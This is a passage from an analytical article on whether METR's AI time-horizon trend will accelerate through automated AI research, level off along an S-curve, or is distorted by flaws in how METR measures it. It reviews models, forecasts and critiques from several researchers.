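| 5 | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 35 months | 80 months |
| 30 | 38 months | 120 months |

Acceleration of this size is hard to detect early. After 16 months, the accelerating horizon is only about one doubling ahead of the steady one, which is less than the uncertainty METR has reported for some individual models. The gap becomes very large over the following year.

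The formula gives an infinite value at 40 months, but it describes impossible events well before then. For the 50th doubling, developers would have about 17 hours to design, train and test a better system. The equation sets no minimum time for a training run and no limit on how much software can get out of a given set of chips. It also assumes that a and b stay constant far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. The 40-month figure therefore shouldn't be read as a date by which anything will happen.

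(An infinite time horizon is a different matter, because it takes only a finite amount of ability. Software of infinite quality is impossible.)

### What a fixed supply of computing power does to the loop

The equation so far leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. A million automated researchers who share a fixed number of chips will spend much of their time waiting for results. To include this, we can replace L with a combination of labor and computing power C:

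research effort = L^θ × C^(1 − θ)

Here θ is the importance of labor, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L grows in proportion to A while C stays fixed, the growth rate depends on A^(θa − b). The loop then accelerates only if θa exceeds b.

Tadepalli cites an estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which suggests a θ of about one third. The ratio a/b would then have to exceed three for fully automated research on a fixed number of chips to speed up, and none of the four central estimates is that high. With a ratio of 1.2, the research would slow down.

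Smaller productivity gains also translate into less than proportional gains in research effort. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* makes this point about an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive. With a θ of one third, multiplying labor by 1.6 raises research effort by only 17%.

The formula also assumes that labor can always substitute for some experiments, but the evidence is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu, whose 2025 results Tadepalli reports, estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily one input can replace another. If it is above one, enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing power; at zero, no amount can. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computing and −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest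 models. The loop could therefore continue on fixed hardware if researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models, but it would stall if they have to test every important idea at full scale.

Better researchers can also choose better experiments. Forecasters call this ability *research taste*, and it is the main reason to think a shortage of chips might slow the loop less than these calculations suggest. An AI system with excellent taste would learn more from the same chips, and the formula omits this effect if it counts only the quantity of labor.

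### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the equation is that it treats many poor researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, avoids this by separating two kinds of progress: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and *efficiency*, their research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. He then asks what it would take to produce a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers.

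His model requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

For each kind of progress, he calculates a return, which has to exceed one for growth to speed up. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07. This means that when cumulative research effort doubles, AI systems become about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to double research effort again.

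To estimate the capability return, he combines METR's 131-day doubling time with the distribution of task lengths in METR's task suite. Under his central assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people still had to do 40% of the work, one doubling would reduce that share to 16% and another to about 6%. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which his scenario holds fixed. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

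Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran the model with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and in 49% of them both returns exceeded one. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period before AI systems did much of the research.

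His firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Estimates of that growth rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. METR's time horizon tracks the other condition, which is more likely to hold anyway, so a steep curve is weak evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

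The capability estimate may also be wrong. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to just 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, and the model works only if the same pattern holds for projects that take months. He also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should, and the possibility of AI systems with better research taste than any human, which makes it look less likely. A return just above one would produce only mild acceleration. At 1.07, the growth rate would eventually rise by about 5% each time cumulative research effort doubled.

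### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known forecasts of a research feedback loop come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In the project's current model, AI systems first automate coding, then acquire research taste, and finally improve themselves with little human help.

The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, which is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *superhuman AI researcher* comes later, when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

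AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

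The original version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when coding would be automated. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this a huge weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different assumptions about how sharply the horizon curve bends upwards led to vastly different dates. They prefer to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

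In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they changed their forecast sharply in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

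They tried several methods of forecasting that date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
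| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | median of February 2027 |

The methods based on research taste, Anthropic's ratings and staff reports don't include any further acceleration from the feedback loop. Most of the change in the group's forecast therefore comes from a higher estimate of the current speed, and a reader who doubts the loop could still forecast late 2027 or 2028.

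The February date deserves less weight than the others. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. Keeping only the rare runs that match the speedup leaves the model's other assumptions in place, and at least one of them may be wrong. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

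The estimate of current speed is uncertain too. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. If labor's θ is one third, as assumed earlier, a 1.7-fold increase in research effort would take nearly five times as much labor. That would be a very large effect for AI to have had already, so outsiders have good reason to want to see the evidence.

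Other close observers have also moved their forecasts earlier, though not all by as much. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date by a lot.

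## The case that growth will level off

No physical or economic quantity grows exponentially for ever, and the time horizon has risen alongside inputs whose exponential growth must eventually end. If training compute kept growing at its 2019 to early 2025 pace for another twelve years, it would increase 100 million times. Money, chips and suitable problems for reinforcement learning are also limited, though it is unclear exactly where those limits lie.

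People who expect a plateau can also explain seven years of repeated doubling, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. An epidemic, for example, grows at a nearly constant percentage rate while almost everyone is still susceptible, so early case numbers are of very little use in predicting how many people will eventually catch the disease.

### How small the difference is at first

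Suppose an exponential curve predicts a horizon of E hours on some date, and growth really follows a logistic curve that began at the same rate but has a ceiling of L hours. The horizon on that date is then

E / (1 + E/L)

With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, or half a work year, the S-curve reaches 91 hours when the exponential reaches 100. The table starts from roughly 40 hours in September 2026 and assumes that the exponential doubles every 3.6 months.

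| Date | Exponential | S-curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 40 hours | 38 hours |
| January 2027 | 100 hours | 91 hours |
| June 2027 | 250 hours | 200 hours |
| October 2027 | 500 hours | 333 hours |
| January 2028 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
| May 2028 | 2,000 hours | 667 hours |

At a time horizon of 91 hours, the S-curve is about two weeks behind the exponential. That is a 9% gap, which METR cannot detect, since its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its ability.

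Errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task also make the height of any ceiling uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for this uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, a fitted ceiling is too high by that factor, but the date at which the curve bends stays the same.

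### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. The University of Pennsylvania researchers used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

Ge and colleagues attribute the growth to two technologies. The first is the *base model*, their term for everything a language model can do without special training in reasoning. Base models improved exponentially while developers enlarged them and their training data, until scaling further became too expensive. The second technology, reasoning training, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and then kept the horizon rising. The researchers expect reasoning to level off as well, because technologies tend to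 improve fastest just after their introduction.

Their formula is

horizon = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning)

The values of "base" and "reasoning" depend on a model's release date, while g₁ and g₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. Because the effects of the two technologies multiply, the same improvement in reasoning adds more hours to the horizon of a strong base model than to that of a weak one. If g₂ were 7, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon eight times as long.

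Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the base and reasoning curves, which they call *link functions*: logistic curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made by joining polynomials). In the logistic version, both terms rise from 0 towards 1, so the horizon cannot exceed g₁ × (1 + g₂). Only a new technology, which would need a new term in the formula, could raise the horizon above that limit.

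A logistic curve has its *inflection point* at half its ceiling. The number of hours it adds each month rises until that point and falls afterwards. Ge and colleagues estimate that base models passed this point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would reach it on 6 June 2026. They also fitted one S-curve to the horizons without separating base models from reasoning, which put the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

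### What the ceiling applies to

This argument depends most on the assumption that the horizon itself has a ceiling. Limits on computing power, or on how good a model can get at a single step, don't necessarily imply such a ceiling.

In the earlier model of fatal errors, halving an agent's error rate doubles its horizon. If its share of correct steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the gains shrink and a chart of accuracy would level off, but the length of task the agent can complete doubles each time. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others that found this kind of compounding.

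Whether progress looks like a plateau therefore depends on what the vertical axis measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. This objection applies equally to both sides if they are arguing about capability in general. A forecast of METR's time horizon is a narrower claim that later measurements can contradict. For that claim, the burden is on Ge and colleagues to show that the horizon, measured in hours, is likely to reach a ceiling.

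### How much the fit proves

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's horizons. A lower error means a closer fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure tried to match |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | horizons |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | 204 | results on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | logarithms of horizons |
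| Base and reasoning, splines | 512 | results on individual tasks |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | 2,875 | results on individual tasks |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimize that error. METR's procedure uses logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours. The table uses squared errors in minutes, which give the early models almost no weight. Giving GPT-2 two minutes instead of two seconds is an error of nearly six doublings, but it adds only about 4 to the total before averaging, while missing o3's 110 minutes by 10% adds 121. The S-curve's low error therefore mostly shows that it passes close to the last few models.

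The exponential version's very poor score is also misleading. If its reasoning term is close to zero, the formula becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could have at least matched METR's score of 340. Its much worse score must come from the fitting procedure rather than the exponential shape.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it, which favors curves with more adjustable parameters. The logistic version has six, compared with two for METR's exponential. They present their model as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted METR.

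The split between base models and reasoning rests on even less data. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and the newest came out more than six months before the estimated inflection point for reasoning. The last leading model without such training was the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated inflection point for base models. Every later time horizon reflects both the base model and its reasoning training. Slower growth from base models and faster growth from reasoning could produce much the same total, so the data can hardly show that base models have levelled off.

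### The forecasts against later measurements

The single S-curve implies a low ceiling on time horizons. It reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, in June 2025. On METR's original suite, o3, released that April, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109 minutes. If the curve passed near these models in June, it would level off at about 220 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the paper's data. Its horizon on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above that ceiling. METR added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. One noisy measurement could be a fluke, but later models had much longer horizons.

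Those models were tested on the enlarged suite, on which GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about 5.7 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice that, its minimum for Claude Mythos Preview was nearly three times that, and the reported work week for GPT-6 Astra was seven times that. TH2 is yet another suite, but the change of tasks would have to inflate the results enormously for the single S-curve to hold.

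The version with separate base and reasoning curves does better. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, the time horizon on that date would be about 7 hours if we start from GPT-5's horizon on the original suite, or about 11 hours if we start from its horizon on the enlarged one.

By then both curves have passed their inflection points, so each has reached at least half its maximum and the horizon can at most quadruple. The base curve passed its inflection point in 2024 and has probably completed most of its growth, so the horizon is more likely to double. On the enlarged suite, it would then level off at about 23 hours, or 46 at most.

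GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon of 40 hours is well above the likely plateau and slightly below the extreme one. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd reached a similar estimate, 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, using Anthropic's capabilities index. But Todd's method converts index points into doublings of the horizon at a fixed rate, so its estimates would keep rising with the index even if actual horizons had stopped growing.

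The proposed S-curve and the old exponential were both too low even before their forecasts diverged. In April 2026, METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of about 5 hours on the original task suite or 8 hours on the enlarged one, but Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

This is strong evidence against a plateau at the level Ge and colleagues' curves implied, but little evidence for or against one at 500 or 5,000 hours. Anyone can fit a new S-curve to the longer record and get a later inflection point. That flexibility weakens the argument, because an estimated ceiling that has to be raised after every new model can't be used to predict how the next model will perform.

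### Can new S-curves replace old ones?

The usual reply to the S-curve argument is that developers find new methods as each old one reaches its limits, and that a series of S-curves can add up to an exponential.

Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by eight over a year and then produces no further gains. If a new method arrives every year, the horizon doubles every four months on average. On METR's logarithmic chart, this growth would look like a staircase with rounded steps, and with only a dozen noisy measurements it would be hard to distinguish from a straight line. But if one method arrives a year late, the horizon stops growing for a year.

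Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed set of technologies that are all improving from the start. The doubling time lengthens each time one of them levels off. If four technologies contribute equally, for example, the growth rate falls from 4 units to 3, then to 2, 1 and 0. The doubling time measured by METR became shorter after 2024, so something new must have started to contribute, and according to the paper itself, that was reasoning. The history therefore supports the reply.

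Even if new S-curves keep replacing old ones, progress could stall between them. The time horizon barely changed for 14 months after GPT-4, as expected in a gap between two S-curves. It began to rise again shortly before o1-preview, since METR's leading models include a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 that had no reasoning training. That gap was short, but two or three successful transitions between curves are too few to estimate how long the next might take, and Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

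Developers would need new methods often to keep the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. A method that multiplies the horizon by eight would sustain that pace for less than 11 months, and one that multiplies it by 64 would sustain it for about 22 months.

Growth is more likely to level off if progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Ge and colleagues concede that they could divide their two technologies further, into components such as data preparation, training methods and model design. If dozens of small improvements overlap, a delay in any one hardly matters. Evidence since 2024 suggests at least one large advance, because the acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in fields that suit reinforcement learning. Growth that relies so heavily on one method is more likely to stall when that method stops producing gains.

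The best-informed outside opinion on the near future comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review and that it had no confidence in this conclusion. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to about 400 in a year, so growth could still level off at 1,000 hours even if METR is right about that year.

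### What would tell the curves apart

On an S-curve, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the early doubling time is 3.6 months, the horizon takes 4.0 months to grow from a sixteenth to an eighth of its ceiling, another 4.4 to reach a quarter, and another 5.7 to reach half. It can't double again after that because it never quite reaches the ceiling.

To identify a plateau, researchers would need to see the doubling time keep lengthening over at least two or three doublings, and at several companies. A single slow doubling might only mean that growth has changed to a slower exponential, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts, and a single developer can fall behind for reasons specific to that company.

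How soon this could happen depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the leading models should still be below it in September 2027, when exponential growth would put them at about 400. If it is 1,000 hours, the exponential curve and the one that levels off differ by only a factor of two in January 2028 and a factor of three in May.

METR would have to measure all these models on one suite, with plenty of tasks longer than the horizons it is trying to estimate. It would also have to rule out the possibility that it gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for with the available data. If it did, the human times for the longest tasks would be too short, and so would the estimated horizons of the newest models. The curve could then appear to flatten while the models kept improving at the old rate.

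## The case that the curve is an unreliable measure

If METR's human times for its longest tasks are wrong, its curve could be too steep or too flat. Many other errors affect a forecast less. For example, if people need only half as long for every task as METR estimates, every point on the logarithmic chart is one doubling too high, but the doubling time is still correct. An error changes the growth rate only if it is larger for some models than for others, so the most worrying errors are those that affect new models more than old ones.

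### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call the time horizon an arbitrary measure in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They object to measuring how hard a task is for an AI system by how long it takes people. They don't dispute the quality of METR's tasks, and they praise one that asks for a program to process payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any, which has a 3,000-word specification and takes people nearly 24 hours.

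Marcus and Davis give the example of counting the words in a passage. The time a person needs depends almost entirely on the passage's length, though it also increases if the alphabet has unfamiliar rules for where words end. They think someone could put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half the answers right on both. Its time horizon would then be 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which set the testers chose. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

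METR concedes part of this. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, it accepts that horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. The note also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. The researcher who wrote the note, and who also worked on the 2025 paper, says he still doesn't know why.

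A time horizon therefore depends on the collection of tasks as well as the AI system. Researchers can test the objection to METR's own collection by checking whether AI systems fail more often on the tasks that take people longer.

### The October 2026 reanalysis

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. The statisticians dropped that assumption and worked out each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, much as an examiner can tell how hard a question is from which students get it right. They then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

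To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and used it to predict results on the fifth. Their curve predicted better than a close variant of METR's formula on all 12 measures they tried.

Marcus and Davis's objection mostly fails on this collection, because human time strongly predicts difficulty across the suite as a whole. The main exception is tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

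The faster growth since 2024 might seem to show only that the leading models passed through an easy stretch of the scale. They crossed most of that range between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour.

The reanalysis doesn't support that explanation. Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to line up with METR's, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat range, so its horizons rise in step with ability, whereas a strict measure of human time would jump from 2 minutes to 30. METR badly misestimated the horizons of several GPT-4-era models, in some cases by more than its own 95% confidence interval allowed. But the exponential shape isn't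 an artifact of the flat range, and the statisticians don't dispute it. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

Tasks longer than those METR has measured matter more for a forecast. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. If difficulty hardly rises between one-week and one-month tasks, horizons will leap across that range without any speed-up in the underlying progress, and if it rises steeply, they will seem to stall. Until someone checks how difficulty rises with task length above 30 hours, a bend in the curve there would be weak evidence for either a feedback loop or a ceiling.

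### The people METR timed

Witkin criticizes the human times themselves. METR recruited the engineers who supplied them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and each task in the 2025 paper had only about three successful timings. He considers it extremely unscientific to generalize from so few people, all from one social network, to software engineers in general.

He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, so that slow workers earned more. But METR also paid bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get $200 for finishing (half the hourly rate times the average time) and a further $400 for beating everyone else's time. Someone who dawdled for six hours would earn $800 in total, while the fastest person, at three hours, would earn $900. That rewards speed, especially for people who have other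 work waiting, but only one person can be the fastest, so those who don't expect to win do have some reason to take their time.

In its replies, METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. Other choices METR made make the times too short. Using the ordinary average of the successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%, and so would treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

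Witkin is right that three timings give a poor estimate of how long any one task takes. The trend is much less affected, since random errors largely cancel out over many tasks. If METR's acquaintances are 30% faster or slower than other engineers at everything, every point shifts by the same proportion and the growth rate stays the same.

A bias that grows with task length changes the slope, but not by much over the whole chart. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the error is one doubling out of 13, and the doubling time is off by about 8%.

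The bias may run in the opposite direction from the one Witkin suspects. If people give up more often on long tasks, only the quickest finish, so METR records too short a time for those tasks and underestimates the newest models' horizons.

### Tasks that are too tidy

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are contrived. METR's own 2025 paper lists five ways in which they differ from real work: a program scores them, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. On the messier half of the longer tasks, no model in that paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

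METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than economically valuable work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It responds that in the 2025 data, models improved on the messier tasks at about the same pace as on the tidy ones. That is a good answer for the years it covers, but the data end in early 2025, before most of the growth now in dispute.

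When a reader commented on Witkin's article in Transformer that the chart must be worth something as evidence, Witkin replied that nobody should change their view of the pace of progress because of it, since there is too much noise to tell how fast AI is improving. He doesn't accept other benchmarks as confirmation either, saying that many of them use guesses of how long tasks take humans and that AI companies tune their models for all of them.

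Errors in human timing don't justify a conclusion this strong. On one task suite, the horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, far more than any plausible error in estimating how long people take to do a five-hour job. His point about companies tuning their models is harder to answer, because tuning could exaggerate progress more with every new model.

### Reliability above 50%

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% and still more at 95%. Naam's figure for the model's 80% horizon, about 4 hours, supports him, since it is well within the range of METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially, from only a few seconds in early 2020, though it is much shorter than the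 50% horizon.

METR expects the same at still higher success rates, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two horizons aren't independent measurements. METR reads both off one fitted curve with two adjustable numbers. As METR explains, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon on the original suite but, as The Decoder noted, about the same 80% horizon as older models.

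The curve can't give a usable estimate of a model's 99% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 90 seconds if the slope is 0.6, and about 6 seconds if it is 0.4. The result depends almost entirely on the slope, which METR estimates mostly from tasks where the model is far less than 99% reliable.

METR would have to measure 99% reliability directly, which takes many tasks. A model with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing 20 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 20 tasks doesn't show that it is 99% reliable. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 300 in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 straight passes is roughly the minimum evidence for claiming 99% reliability. METR also estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. Ten ranges would need 3,000 tasks, and TH1.1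 has 228.

Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon is zero.

Marcus therefore has a point that METR can't answer with its current method. Nobody knows how long a task can be before AI systems become too unreliable to leave unchecked, or how fast that length is growing.

### The longest tasks

METR's newest results depend on its longest tasks, for which the human completion times are least reliable. In TH1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. The original suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 such tasks, so the newer suite added long tasks without increasing the number that METR had timed people on.

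An error in METR's estimates of task length would distort recent growth far more than the long-run trend. The measured horizon tripled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, using the 16-hour minimum for Mythos Preview, which is about 1.6 doublings. If METR's estimates for tasks of around 16 hours are double the true length, the real growth was only 0.6 doublings, and the true doubling time over those months was 2.7 times as long as the measured one. The METR researcher Tom Cunningham raised this problem inside METR. METR accepts that it could have overestimated or underestimated how much progress accelerated in 2025.

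The shortage of hard tasks adds to the uncertainty, as the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the result was very noisy. Running each task several times is of only limited help. Fithian and Nguyen found that a system's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

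With so little data at the top, small technical choices also affect the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The long-run trend hardly changes, because taking 20% off the last point adds about 4% to the doubling time since GPT-4.

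Replacing the suite had a larger effect, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to having no rigid rule for which tasks belong in the suite. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On identical tasks, that change raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR considers the software change a small part of the overall change, and the differences are well inside its confidence intervals.

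A month after TH1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already complete almost all of its tasks.

### How much TH2 repairs

METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, addresses the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America reports that it includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite. A time horizon of about 40 hours measured on TH2 therefore deserves more trust than the same result on TH1.1 would.

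The human times are a harder problem, because longer tasks cost more to time. Timing three people on a one-month task would take about 500 hours, or $25,000 to $50,000 at METR's 2025 rates before any bonuses, and some of the people would fail. METR can hardly do this for dozens of tasks, so it has to rely more on estimates as its tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty in the title of their update, which ends "are getting harder to measure".

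A new suite also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4 properly, METR would have to run both on the same tasks, but companies withdraw old models. Partly for this reason, METR retested only 14 of the 33 models on its original list for TH1.1. The estimate of 3.6 months per doubling is reassuringly close to earlier ones, but when METR replaced the suite once before, the doubling time changed by a fifth.

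METR has partly addressed the complaint about contrived tasks. In one new test, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, told MIT Technology Review that the move towards creative tasks was welcome but that much more work was needed. Such tasks are difficult to place on a time-horizon chart, because a model that never produces a useful design has no success rate to fit a curve to.

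### Answers that models have already seen

If the solution to a task is on the internet, a model may have learned it in training. Witkin notes that about a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He could match 35 of the task families in METR's 2025 suite to METR's own ratings of this risk. Eleven of those families consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

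This kind of error can make the curve steeper. GPT-2 couldn't have benefited from solutions that appeared after its training, but newer models may have seen them, and larger models memorize more. Witkin can't say how much this inflated the scores, and nobody else has published a figure.

Companies can get a similar effect without the answers. They use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of programming problems that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are of this type. METR admits that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, it would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. It also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If it guesses well, models will improve faster on its tasks than on others of the same length.

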